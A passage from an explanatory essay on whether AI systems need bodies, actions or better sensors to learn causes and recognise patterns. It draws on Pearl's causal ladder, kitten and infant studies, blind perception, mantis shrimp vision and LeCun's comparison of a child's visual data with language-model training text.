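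The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest level, seeing, covers what we can infer about one thing from observing another, such as how likely recovery is among patients who took a drug. The second, doing, covers the effects of interventions, such as how likely recovery would be if doctors gave everyone the drug. The third, imagining, covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Answers at one level are not enough to answer questions at a higher level unless the reasoner adds assumptions about what causes what.

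Suppose a hospital records whether each pneumonia patient took a certain drug (X = 1) and whether the patient's lungs were clear two weeks later (Y = 1). Half the patients took it. Out of every 100, the records show:

| | Lungs clear | Lungs not clear |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 40 | 10 |
| Did not take it | 10 | 40 |

80% of the patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 20% of the others. One explanation is that the drug works, in which case 80% would recover if doctors gave it to everyone. Pearl writes this as P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.8, where "do" means that somebody set X from outside.

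Another explanation is that the drug does nothing. Suppose half the patients have mild cases, and the drug comes in large tablets that very ill patients struggle to swallow, so 90% of the mild cases take it but only 10% of the severe ones do. Suppose also that 87.5% of the mild cases and 12.5% of the severe ones recover whether or not they take it. Recovery among those who took the drug is then 0.9 × 87.5% + 0.1 × 12.5% = 80%, and among the others it is 20%. The records are the same as before. But if doctors gave everyone the drug, only 50% would recover, because half the patients would still be severe cases.

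Collecting more records of the same kind cannot decide between the explanations. Both predict the same table, so Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged. The records do limit what the recovery rate could be if everyone took the drug. Of every 100 patients, 40 took it and recovered, and they would do so again under that policy. Another 10 took it and did not recover. Nobody knows how the remaining 50 would respond to it, so the rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

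A trial would show which explanation is right. If doctors tossed a coin to decide who gets the drug, severity could no longer influence the choice. If the drug works as in the first explanation, 80% would recover with it and 20% without it. If it does nothing, 50% would recover in both groups. Even the trial would not fully answer the question about the individual patient. If it showed 80% and 20%, then of every 100 patients who took the drug, 80 would recover, and at most 20 of those would have recovered without it. The chance that a patient who took the drug and recovered needed it is therefore between 75% and 100%.

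None of this may matter for recognition in the narrow sense. As long as the hospital carries on as before, a program that guesses from the pharmacy records which patients recovered will be right 80% of the time under either explanation. But once the hospital starts giving everyone the drug, a program that predicts recovery for everyone will be right 80% of the time if the drug works and 50% of the time if it doesn't. An X-ray model that has learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease also becomes less accurate when conditions change. So the action claim is false for a recogniser that only faces the conditions it learned from, but plausible when conditions change or when the hidden variable the system has to infer is itself a cause.

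### Learning about causes without acting

One way to learn about causes without intervening is to look at the order of events. The records alone also fit a third explanation, in which only patients who have already recovered can take the drug. That explanation is false if every patient took the drug before their lungs cleared. But the order doesn't distinguish between the two earlier explanations, because the drug comes first in both. Similarly, a barometer falls before a storm but doesn't cause it.

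Better measurement can also help. If the hospital records how severe each case is, an analyst can compare patients of equal severity. If the drug does nothing, 87.5% of mild cases recover with or without it. If the drug accounts for the whole difference, 80% of mild cases recover with it and 20% without it. A new sensor would therefore let the analyst distinguish these possibilities without an experiment, so better sensors and the ability to act are partly substitutes. The analyst still has to assume that there is no other hidden cause, which the coin toss in the trial makes unnecessary. With more variables, or with continuous rather than yes-or-no measurements, statistical methods can sometimes infer the direction of a cause from observations alone, but they also depend on assumptions, such as the form of the noise.

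In a natural experiment, a chance event changes X from outside, as doctors would in a trial. Suppose the pharmacy runs out of the drug for a week, for reasons unrelated to the patients. The recovery rate that week falls from its usual 50% to 20% if the drug works, and stays at 50% if it does nothing. But an observer has to wait for such an event, and has to be right that it was unrelated to the patients. If the pharmacy ran out because of an epidemic, the patients that week may have been sicker.

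Other people's experiments are probably an AI's most important source of knowledge about causes. A program that reads the report of a drug trial learns the result of an intervention without making one. Text written by people is full of such reports, from medical journals to complaints that a recipe failed after someone left out the eggs. A model trained on this text doesn't intervene in anything itself, but its data are more than observations in Pearl's sense. This weakens the argument that a system that only predicts text must stay on the lowest level of Pearl's ladder of causation. Bakshi, who accepts Pearl's view that such systems are stuck there, reports that by early 2026 reasoning models had become better at questions about interventions but were still unreliable on what would have happened otherwise. He attributes the improvement to completing patterns in text that sounds causal. But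 if those patterns include the results of real experiments, completing them can give the right answer, at least for causes that someone has already investigated.

### Watching someone else experiment

A new question needs a new experiment. Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether an AI has to learn how to experiment by doing it. They trained agents only to imitate recordings of an expert, and the agents never acted during training. In the recordings, the expert changed variables in a small artificial system to find out which affected which, then used the result to reach a goal.

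The researchers then let the agents act in systems whose causal links had never appeared in the recordings. The agents ran their own experiments and used the results, so the procedure they had learned carried over to new cases. In a harder setting where the agents had to work from images, explanations in words helped them learn this procedure. A language model that had learned only by predicting text could also apply such a strategy after seeing a few worked examples with explanations.

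Watching had taught the agents how to find a cause, but they still had to act in a new system to learn which cause was at work there. Lampinen and colleagues used simplified environments, and they call it an open question whether agents could learn such strategies from passive data in practice without those simplifications. They don't think passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect models with some active training to develop more robust strategies. Their results count against the view that an agent must practise interventions before it can make them, but fit the weaker view that practice makes learning more efficient or more reliable.

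### What robust agents must know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions across a wide enough range of changes to that environment. The model is exact if the agent's decisions are perfect, and may be slightly wrong if they fall slightly short.

The hospital example shows roughly why. Suppose an agent can choose between a fixed sum and a bet that pays £1 if a patient recovers. For a patient who took the drug under the old policy, the bet is worth 80p whether or not the drug works. Once doctors give the drug to everyone, the bet is worth 80p if the drug works and 50p if it does nothing. To choose well under the new policy, the agent must in some way know whether the drug works. An outsider can raise the fixed sum until the agent stops betting, and work out from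 that sum how effective the agent takes the drug to be. The proof keeps the payoffs fixed and varies the environment in small steps instead, but it also finds the point where the best decision switches.

The theorem applies only if the agent does well under a very large set of changes, including artificial ones that it might never meet. The agent's decisions must also not alter the variables it is deciding about, so it resembles a forecaster more than a robot. A recogniser that works in one hospital under one policy meets neither condition and needs no causal model.

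The theorem is about what a robust agent knows, and it doesn't require the agent to have learned it by intervening or to have a body. But an agent that had seen only the table of patients, and had no other knowledge or luck, could not be robust, because the table fits two models that call for different decisions. The missing information could come from the agent's own trial, someone else's trial, a shortage at the pharmacy or a correct assumption about what can cause what.

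*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do change their surroundings. It considers an agent that can observe its environment completely and has to reach goals made up of several steps. If the agent succeeds reliably at a wide enough range of such goals, one can work out from its choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The longer the sequences of steps it can handle, the more accurate its hidden model of the environment must be. An agent that only aims at the next step need not have such a model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this work for decisions under uncertainty. Such results are called selection theorems because they show what internal structure agents must have if they are selected for performing well.

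### Whether the action must be physical, and the agent's own

The kind of action an agent needs depends on the variable it is studying. A program can test a line of code by itself, but somebody has to give a drug to people to find out what it does to them. A simulation could replace that experiment only if it already contained the right answer, which its programmers would have had to get from the physical world. So some actions have to be physical, but the AI doesn't need its own body to have them carried out. The cooperative human in Ma and Narayanan's example could hand out the drug, or a hospital could agree to run a trial the AI had designed.

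Who carries out an experiment often makes no difference to what can be learned from it. Suppose one of 1,024 switches controls a lamp. Trying them one at a time in random order takes about 512 attempts on average. If the switches are numbered in binary, ten tests are enough. Each test turns on only the switches with a 1 in a particular position, and whether the lamp lights gives that digit of the right switch's number. Fewer attempts are needed entirely because of how the tests were chosen. Someone who read a record of the ten tests and their results would learn exactly as much about which switch controls the lamp as the person who ran them.

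An agent that acts for itself can ask questions nobody else has thought of and choose each test based on the last result. It also knows why the variable it is testing changed. If it tosses a coin to decide who gets a drug, it can be sure that the severity of a patient's illness played no part, whereas if it reads a doctor's records, it can't tell whether the doctor noticed something about the patients and left it out of the notes. An agent that acts without much thought loses some of this knowledge, because whatever led it to act may also have affected the outcome. A good record of a randomised trial may then be more useful than a lot of careless experience.

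Other people's experiments are a poor substitute for an agent's own on one subject, which is how its movements change what it senses. A robot has to learn how its arm responds to its motors and how its camera view shifts as it turns, and records from a robot with a different arm or camera will only partly apply. A system without a body doesn't have this problem. The case for needing a body would be much stronger if learning about one's own movements were also necessary for seeing other things properly. A famous experiment with pairs of kittens was designed to test whether it is.

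## What people and animals show about senses, movement and thought

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein put ten pairs of kittens, most of which had grown up in the dark, into a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair could walk around, while the other rode in a small box linked to copy the first kitten's movements, so both saw roughly the same walls go by. Held and Hein then tested each kitten on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and far beneath it on the other. The kittens that had walked stepped down on the shallow side, but those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. Held and Hein concluded that kittens have to move themselves to learn to guide their behaviour by sight.

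People still cite this experiment in arguments against AI. Colarossi, in *Focusing On The Brain, Ignoring the Body*, argues that an AI without a body is bound to fail. He quotes the claim, from a book by Sandra and Matthew Blakeslee, that a kitten carried everywhere would be "effectively blind for life". Held and Hein's results contradict this, because the kittens that had been carried passed the same tests after two days of moving freely in a lit room. The experiment is therefore evidence that a kitten learns from its own movement, but not that missing this experience early does lasting harm.

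### What the ridden kittens lacked

*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reviews several follow-up studies from Held's laboratory. In one, each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. It later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used for walking and failed with the other. The same kitten took both tests, so riding had not simply made it stiff or timid.

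The cliff test, however, measures how a kitten moves its legs, and only indirectly what it sees. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, report an objection that both kittens in a pair may have seen the drop equally well, and that the one that was carried had not yet learned to connect what it saw to its movements. The results with separate eyes also fit this explanation, if a kitten has to learn the connection separately for each eye. If the objection is right, the experiment is evidence about motor control and shows little about pattern recognition.

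Another explanation is boredom. Walk and colleagues suspected that kittens that were carried paid less attention to their surroundings, so they gave some kittens that couldn't walk toy racing cars to watch. Others could make their cart move by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups passed the cliff test, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention failed. This suggests that kittens don't need to walk to pass the test, but these kittens could still move their heads and eyes, and Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that they may have learned from those movements instead.

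Held also studied adults who wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. People adapted when they moved their own hand in view, but not when an experimenter moved it for them. In another version, people adapted if they walked around but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. People who controlled the wheelchair themselves didn't adapt either, so controlling their own movement was not enough. They apparently had to make the kind of movement that was later tested. Other laboratories had trouble repeating Held's findings. Some found no difference between active and passive movement, and a few found that people adapted without moving at all. According to Bermejo and colleagues, researchers at the time came to agree that active movement helps people adapt but is not essential. Some psychologists today still think it is essential, and some regard it as part of perception itself.

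Most of these experiments change two things at once. The passive subject loses control over the movement, and often also receives different or less regular sensations. In a modern version, two mice stood on large balls in front of screens with their heads fixed in place, and one mouse's walking drove both balls and both screens. The other mouse's visual cortex developed less well, but this may have been because it could still move its legs in its own way, so what it saw didn't match what it did.

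Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to vary only who controlled the movement. They blindfolded 35 pairs of people and gave each person a device that turned the distance to an object into the strength of a vibration. Both devices were fixed to one bar. One person slid the bar past two objects, 5 and 8 centimetres wide, while the other let their hand follow, and both then judged which object was wider. There was no evidence that being in control improved perception. The result is harder to interpret because several participants said afterwards that they had used strategies other than sensing the objects' positions in space. The participants were also adults, who had learned long before how touch and movement go together. Still, the result fits the earlier point that a record of an experiment can be as informative as carrying it out, at least when the observer receives exactly the same signals.

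### Children who have never crawled or walked

Infants who can crawl are better at finding a hidden toy than others of the same age. At eight and a half months, those who crawl, or who have moved around in a baby-walker, are less likely to keep searching where the toy used to be. Crawling may teach infants about space, or infants who develop quickly may both crawl and find hidden toys early. Studying children who never crawl helps to distinguish these explanations.

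Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) is a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells in the spinal cord that control muscles. Children with type 2 SMA can sit but cannot crawl or walk. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) summarises three studies of such children, aged 20 to 37 months, who had never driven a powered wheelchair. Each study compared them with healthy children of the same age.

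| Children with SMA | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Find an object under one of several cups after the tray has turned 180° | No difference |
| 14 | Follow a hidden object as it moves among three places | SMA group better |
| 12 | Understand and use French words for spatial relations | Equal at understanding, SMA group better at using them |

The children with SMA were especially far ahead in using "in front of" and "behind", which children usually find difficult. Finding no difference with a group of only 12 is weak evidence by itself, because a standard statistical test on two groups of that size would miss even a fairly large difference (0.8 standard deviations) about half the time. But in two of the three studies, the children who could not move around did better on at least one task, which would be strange if crawling were necessary for understanding space.

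Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest two explanations. The children may watch their surroundings more attentively, like the kittens with the racing cars. They may also use language to get adults to move things for them, and so learn what a healthy child learns by moving things. In that case they still benefit from interventions, but adults carry them out. The researchers also warn that these children's brains may develop differently, so healthy children may well learn about space by crawling even though other ways exist.

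Type 1 is more severe. Children with it cannot sit unaided, and without treatment most die in infancy unless a machine helps them breathe. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, looked at the records of 22 such children aged 3 to 11. Some could communicate only by moving their eyes or eyebrows. The children had taken Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the child chooses which of six pieces completes a visual pattern. An examiner pointed to the pieces one at a time, and the child signalled yes or no.

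The median IQ was 120, a score that only about one child in ten exceeds, and the most severely paralysed children did as well as the others. Thirteen of the children also took a grammar test, and their median score was exactly average. Raven's matrices test pattern recognition, so the IQ results are some of the most direct evidence that good recognition doesn't require long experience of handling things.

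The clinic had seen 74 children with type 1, but the study left out any who could not reliably signal yes and no, which probably excluded some with poor understanding. The examiner may also have known the right answer while interpreting a faint eyebrow movement, which could have made them more inclined to see a "yes" at the correct piece.

Other studies have found cognitive problems in children with type 1 spinal muscular atrophy. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier research, including a Brazilian study in which 12 children with type 1 were worse than healthy children at matching pairs, and a German one in which 55% of 20 treated children had cognitive deficits. *Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14 of 32 treated toddlers with type 1 scored below the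 normal range on a cognitive scale, compared with about 5 expected in a healthy group of that size. Children with better hand control had higher cognitive scores, with a correlation of 0.65, but overall strength was not significantly related to cognition.

That is roughly what we would expect if children learn through their hands, but there are at least two other explanations. First, toddlers show what they know largely by handling objects, so a child with weak fingers may understand a task and still fail it. Second, the disease may affect the brain directly. Yang and colleagues cite scans that show white matter changes and smaller brain volume in some patients, and describe two children with type 1 whose IQs were 40 or lower. If the disease damages the brain areas behind both hand control and thought, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

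Good scores from children severely paralysed by spinal muscular atrophy are more informative than poor ones, because a low score has many possible causes. The good scores make it hard to argue that recognition requires walking or handling things. They don't show that a mind can do without a body, because the disease mainly affects movement. These children can still see, hear, feel and choose where to look, and adults carry them about and talk to them.

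### What people born blind know about appearance

Blindness from birth removes a sense but leaves movement intact, so it tests more directly whether better pattern recognition needs better sensors. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, people born blind talk much like everyone else and know a great deal about things that others learn by sight.

Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to sort and rank animals by size, height, shape, skin texture and colour. The groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. Blind and sighted participants both ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* notes that only the sighted participants thought bears were larger than cows. A dairy cow outweighs most bears, so having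 seen the animals didn't obviously lead to a better answer. Studies of this kind measure how closely blind people agree with sighted people, which is not always a measure of accuracy.

Blind and sighted people disagreed most about animals' colour, even though colour was the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly from descriptions such as "elephants are grey". Kim, Elli and Bedny concluded that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that bats are mammals that fly can infer that they have fur and wings. Colour is harder to infer, since a bear can be black, brown or white.

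Language does supply some facts about colour directly. In a study by Connolly and colleagues, all but a few blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables. But when asked to sort fruits and vegetables into groups, the blind participants didn't use colour. Knowing that bananas are yellow seems to have mattered less to them than it does to people who pick out bananas by sight.

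More recent studies find similar differences of detail between blind and sighted people. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people asked to mime words gestured as often as sighted people for objects one can handle, but less often for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle. They also listed fewer perceptual features for animals. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people's judgments of similarity differed more for birds than for places. The blind participants' brains still showed specialised responses to living things. The paper also notes that sighted city-dwellers tend to compare animals by their looks, while experts and people who live close to nature rely more on behaviour and habitat. Someone who groups birds without using their looks may therefore group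 them more like an ornithologist than like a beginner.

Touch can partly make up for a lack of sight. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls properties such as size and shape "remappable", because people usually learn them by sight but can also learn them by touch. People can learn the size and shape of a cup by touch, but hardly those of an elephant, so the agreement about large animals must come mostly from language, models and inference.

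All these studies test knowledge about categories, not whether someone can recognise a particular thing from a signal. A person born blind may know that ripe tomatoes are red, but cannot tell by colour whether the tomato in their hand is ripe. To find out, they need smell or touch, another person, or an instrument that measures colour. People can therefore acquire most knowledge about the visible world without sight, but recognising what only light reveals requires some sensor that responds to light.

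### Gaining sight late

In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether someone born blind who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would recognise them by sight alone after gaining vision. His question is relevant to the sensor claim because it concerns how much a new sensor can do for a mind that already knows the objects.

In the best-known test, Richard Held and his colleagues (2011) worked with five children in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been blind from birth and had recently been treated. Each child felt or saw a simple block and then had to pick it out from two. The children were right 98% of the time when they felt both the sample and the choices, and 92% when they saw both. When they felt the sample and had to find it by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. The researchers later retested some of the children, who had improved greatly without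 any training on the task, in one case within a week.

The philosopher John Schwenkler objected that the children may not have seen the shapes as shapes. As *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* explains, they could have matched one seen block to another by something simpler, such as the number of lines, which would not help them pick out by sight a block they had only felt. Their failure would then come from immature vision and would not show that sight and touch represent space differently. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* also casts doubt on whether the study settled Molyneux's question.

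The two explanations have much the same consequence for the claim about sensors. The children had gained a far better sensor for distant objects and already knew the blocks by touch, but at first they could not match what they saw to what they had felt. In terms of the X-ray example, the limit on what they could recognise rose at once, but their processing needed time to catch up. An AI given a new kind of sensor would probably also need experience or training before it could use the signal, though perhaps much less if it could learn how the new signal relates to those it already interprets.

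### Twelve colour receptors and poor colour discrimination

The eye of the mantis shrimp, a marine crustacean, is a more extreme example of a rich sensor that adds little. It has about twelve types of colour receptor, compared with three in most people, and responds to light from the ultraviolet to the far red. *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans* describes the retina as perhaps the most complex known and counts 20 channels in all, including those for brightness and for polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate.

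Hanne Thoen and colleagues (2014) trained mantis shrimps to pick a particular colour for food, then had them choose between that colour and increasingly similar ones. The animals began to fail when the wavelengths were between 12 and 25 nanometres apart. People can distinguish wavelengths just a few nanometres apart over much of the visible spectrum.

The likely explanation is how the brain uses the receptors. Human vision compares the strengths of overlapping signals. The ratio between two receptors' responses changes smoothly with wavelength, so people can notice even a small shift. Thoen and colleagues proposed that mantis shrimps skip this comparison and identify a colour by the pattern of receptors that respond as the eye scans across it. In the simplest version, only the most strongly excited receptor counts. Twelve receptors spread evenly between 300 and 700 nanometres would then divide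 light into twelve bands about 33 nanometres wide, and two colours within a band would look the same. This loses information in the same way as turning each reading of a noisy pneumonia sensor into a yes or no before combining them.

*Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system*, a 2025 study, found behavioural signs that mantis shrimps compare signals from different receptors, so an account in which they make no such comparisons can't be complete. *Evolution of neural computations* (Zaidi, Marshall and colleagues, 2014), which Thoen co-wrote, describes how mantis shrimps work out colour very early in visual processing, while primates do it later. Early processing may be fast or use few resources, which could matter more to a small predator than fine distinctions. Biologists do not know what the twelve receptors are for, and *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans*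 reports that no known task in nature would require all the colour distinctions they make possible. The finding in *Mantis shrimp identify an object by its shape rather than its color* suggests that mantis shrimps may not rely on colour even when it is available.

Comparing mantis shrimps with people is unfair in some respects. Mantis shrimps respond to ultraviolet light, which people cannot see, and greater intelligence would not let a person distinguish two ultraviolet colours with the naked eye. Their eyes and brains also differ from ours in many ways besides the number of receptors. The example therefore shows that one cannot infer how well an animal or a machine recognises something by counting its sensors, but not that extra receptors are useless. For colour, according to the 2025 study, having more than four receptor types adds little to the ability to tell colours apart.

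### Why seeing farther might have made planning worthwhile

A sense can matter to a species' evolution in ways that tests on individuals would miss. Malcolm MacIver and colleagues proposed in 2017 that long-range vision helped the ancestors of land animals evolve more complex thought. Even clear water absorbs and scatters light, so a fish usually sees things only when they are close. *A short natural history of mental time travels* explains that most of what a fish can see is within striking distance, and that fish have a very fast escape reflex suited to that short range. Looking out over land increases visual range at least a hundredfold.

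Suppose a predator approaches at 5 metres per second. An animal that first sees it at 2 metres has 0.4 seconds to react, enough for a reflex. An animal that sees it at 200 metres has 40 seconds and can compare several escape routes before choosing one. A brain that can imagine those routes uses energy, and on this hypothesis the benefit outweighs the energy used only if the animal can see far enough ahead to use the result.

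Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, tested part of this idea by simulating predators and prey that hunt and flee by sight. Planning gave a significant advantage on land but not in water, and it helped most in habitats like savanna, where open ground alternates with clumps of cover. A plausible reason is that prey have nowhere to hide on completely open ground and can't see far enough to plan in dense cover, while in patchy terrain they can see several routes, some better hidden from the predator than others.

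The simulations show that the hypothesis is consistent, but they cannot show that planning evolved for this reason. The benefit of planning depends on how the researchers modelled animals and landscapes, and fossils do not preserve thoughts. Octopuses do not fit easily with the simplest version of the hypothesis, since their behaviour is complex and their ancestors never lived on land. Land animals also differ from fish in many other ways, such as oxygen supply, that could have affected the evolution of large brains.

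If the hypothesis is right, better eyes made thinking more useful, and natural selection produced brains that could do more of it over many generations. This supports the sensor claim in an unusual way, because the brain itself changed as well as the information it received. The mantis shrimp shows that this doesn't always happen. More sensory information favours more thought only when the animal can gain something by thinking about it.

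### Ten bits per second

People also seem to use very little of what their senses take in. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people act at about 10 bits per second, while their senses gather roughly a billion. If that is right, the senses supply a hundred million times as much information as behaviour requires, and giving a mind still more input may seem pointless.

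The estimate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. A fast typist writes about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit on average, which gives 10 bits per second. A memory champion who memorises a shuffled pack of cards in 13 seconds picks out one of 52! possible orders, which takes 226 bits, or about 17 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) reports that rates for movement, perception and memory are of similar size, even though the tasks use quite different senses and abilities.

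The estimate of 10 bits per second depends on what counts as an outcome. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* explains, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder or blinking between keystrokes does not, because the text stays the same. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski (2025) argue in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. A person who types while standing on a moving bus constantly adjusts dozens of muscles, and none of this shows up in the text. The figure may be a fair estimate of how fast people make deliberate choices, but it does not measure everything the brain processes.

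Even if the figure is correct, people could still gain from better senses, because it can take a lot of input to get a small output right. A radiologist who spends ten seconds on an X-ray and answers yes or no produces at most a tenth of a bit per second. The film may contain tens of millions of bits, nearly all of which have no effect on her answer, but she needs the whole picture because she can't know in advance which part will show the tumour. Likewise, a less noisy pneumonia sensor allows a more accurate diagnosis, although the answer is still yes or no.

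A rate that measures only immediate behaviour also leaves out learning. Most of what a child sees on a given day leads to no particular action, but it may improve how the child sees things years later. Whether the amount a child sees gives it an advantage over a model trained on text is a separate dispute.

### From animals to AI

Some evidence about individual development only seems to conflict with evidence about evolution. A person born blind can plan a journey very well, which is consistent with MacIver's hypothesis because the person inherits a brain from animals and people whose ancestors had sight for hundreds of millions of years. Similarly, a paralysed child's success on Raven's matrices doesn't show that bodies played no part, because the child's brain evolved in animals that moved, and some of its ability to learn about space may be inherited from them.

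An AI model inherits nothing in this way. Its values usually start out random, so training has to supply both what a child inherits and what a child learns. This could make a body more important for an AI than for a child, because the AI must learn about space from scratch. A body could also be less important for an AI, because a model can train on the recorded experience of millions of people, while a kitten has only its own. The studies of kittens and children cannot show which is true.

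The kitten results support the claim that an AI needs a body to recognise patterns better only if an AI learns to connect vision and movement as a kitten does, and if recognising things depends on that connection. An AI that reads X-rays does not control any movement, so it may have no use for the skill that the kittens that were carried failed to show. A household robot would be a closer match, and it might well learn faster by moving around. Even then, engineers could copy what one robot had learned into a thousand others of the same design, which, unlike kittens, could use it without having to move first.

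The good test scores of children with SMA don't prove that an AI could also do without a body. These children have inherited abilities, working senses and people who talk to them, and an AI may lack some of what these contribute. It can learn language from text, for example, but it may not have an adult who notices what it is looking at and names it.

Evolutionary arguments rest on an assumption about when an ability is worth the energy it uses. MacIver's hypothesis is that animals evolved planning when seeing farther made it worth the energy. An AI company can build a system that plans for entirely different reasons, and chess programs plan many moves ahead even though a board position takes only a few dozen bytes to describe. Long-range vision may have made planning worthwhile for vertebrates without being the only thing that can do so.

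The limit of 10 bits per second may not apply to AI. A model that writes 100 tokens a second, with 2 bits of uncertainty in each, produces text at 200 bits per second, and many copies can run at once. Researchers can also retrain an AI system with one source of information added or removed, which they can't do with a human brain, so they can test much more directly what pictures or physical interaction contribute.

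## AI systems trained on text, on images and on physical interaction

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence by training on text. His company, AMI Labs, is building AI that learns from video and other sensor data, so he has a commercial stake in this view. His best-known argument compares how much data a small child takes in by eye with how much text a language model trains on.

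### A four-year-old's eyes and the internet's text

In *World Models*, the slides for an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) estimates a language model's training text at 3 × 10¹³ tokens of 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Someone reading nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to finish it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun counts 2 million optic nerve fibres carrying about 1 byte per second each, which gives 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data by that age.

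The child's lead used to be much larger. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* contains an older version with different inputs:

| | Older version | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text, in bytes | 0.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bytes per second from both eyes | 20 million | 2 million |
| Total seen in 16,000 hours, in bytes | 11.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ |
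| Child's total divided by the text | 58 | 1.3 |

The older version suggested that language models had too little data. The newer one can only be about the kind of data, because the two amounts are about equal. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, which covers a later talk, summarises LeCun's view that video is redundant but contains a lot of information about how the world works.

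Even the rough equality between the child's data and the language model's depends on uncertain figures. LeCun assumes that each optic nerve fibre carries 1 byte, or 8 bits, per second. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reviews measurements from single cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. It gives about 2 to 3 bits per second for rabbits watching flashing spots, and averages of 13 and 21 bits per second for two groups of cells in guinea pigs. At 2 bits per second, the child would have taken in a third as much data as the language model, and at 21 bits per second, more than three times as much.

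The comparison also depends on where along the visual pathway the data are counted. According to *The restless brain*, about 10¹⁰ bits per second reach the retina, 10⁶ leave it, and 10⁴ reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives the signal. Over 16,000 hours, the child has then taken in 800 times as much data as the language model if counted on arrival at the retina, about a twelfth as much if counted on leaving it, and less than a thousandth as much if counted at the cortex. The reduction is partly useful processing. In the workshop report by Fellous and colleagues, the vision researcher Cornelia Fermüller notes that the retina already extracts features, compensates for motion and compresses the signal. Text can also be compressed, and at about 1 bit per character the language model's 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes would shrink to about 10¹³.

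These totals don't measure how much the data reveal about any particular thing. The sentence "The stove is hot" takes only 16 bytes but may teach a child more than an hour of looking at a white wall.

LeCun's answer to the objection that video repeats itself, as reported in *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), is that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In this kind of training, a model predicts hidden parts of the data from the rest, which works only if the parts are related. It would learn nothing from a video in which each frame had nothing to do with the one before. This is a good answer, but it also makes counting bytes a poor way to compare the child with the language model, since some of the bytes only help the child to interpret others.

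Children born blind are a harder case for the argument because they grow up knowing most of what sighted people know about how things look. But they have touch, hearing and movement, which a language model lacks, so they are evidence that people can learn this without vision, not that they could learn it without any senses.

Object recognition may also require far less video than a child sees. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on recordings from three infants who wore head cameras for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 31 months. The recordings total at most about 220 hours per child, or just over 1% of a four-year-old's waking life. The networks still learned fairly sophisticated representations of objects, without built-in assumptions about what objects are like. According to ABAI, an association of behaviour analysts, Vong and colleagues paired one child's head-camera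 video with the speech recorded alongside it. A model trained this way can learn which words go with which objects.

The infants, not the networks, controlled the cameras, so the recordings already reflected what a child chose to look at. LeCun doesn't think control is central to learning either. In *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, an older interview, he says of learning that mostly "we don't do it by actually taking actions, we do it by observing". His argument therefore supports the claim that AI needs better sensors much more than the claim that it needs a body.

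### What text contains about the senses

A model trained only on text knows more about sensory qualities than one would expect if LeCun is right about the kind of data that matters. Marjieh and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, gave GPT models written descriptions of colours, musical tones and other stimuli and asked how similar the stimuli were. The models' answers correlated with people's judgments in every domain. The researchers could even reconstruct the colour wheel from these answers, with purple between red and blue.

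The text must contain this structure, because the way people write about colours reflects how the colours look. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) looks for similar information in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Embeddings are learned from which words occur together, without explicit training on sensation. The researchers built a model that uses them to predict how strongly people connect each of more than 34,000 words with six senses and five parts of the body.

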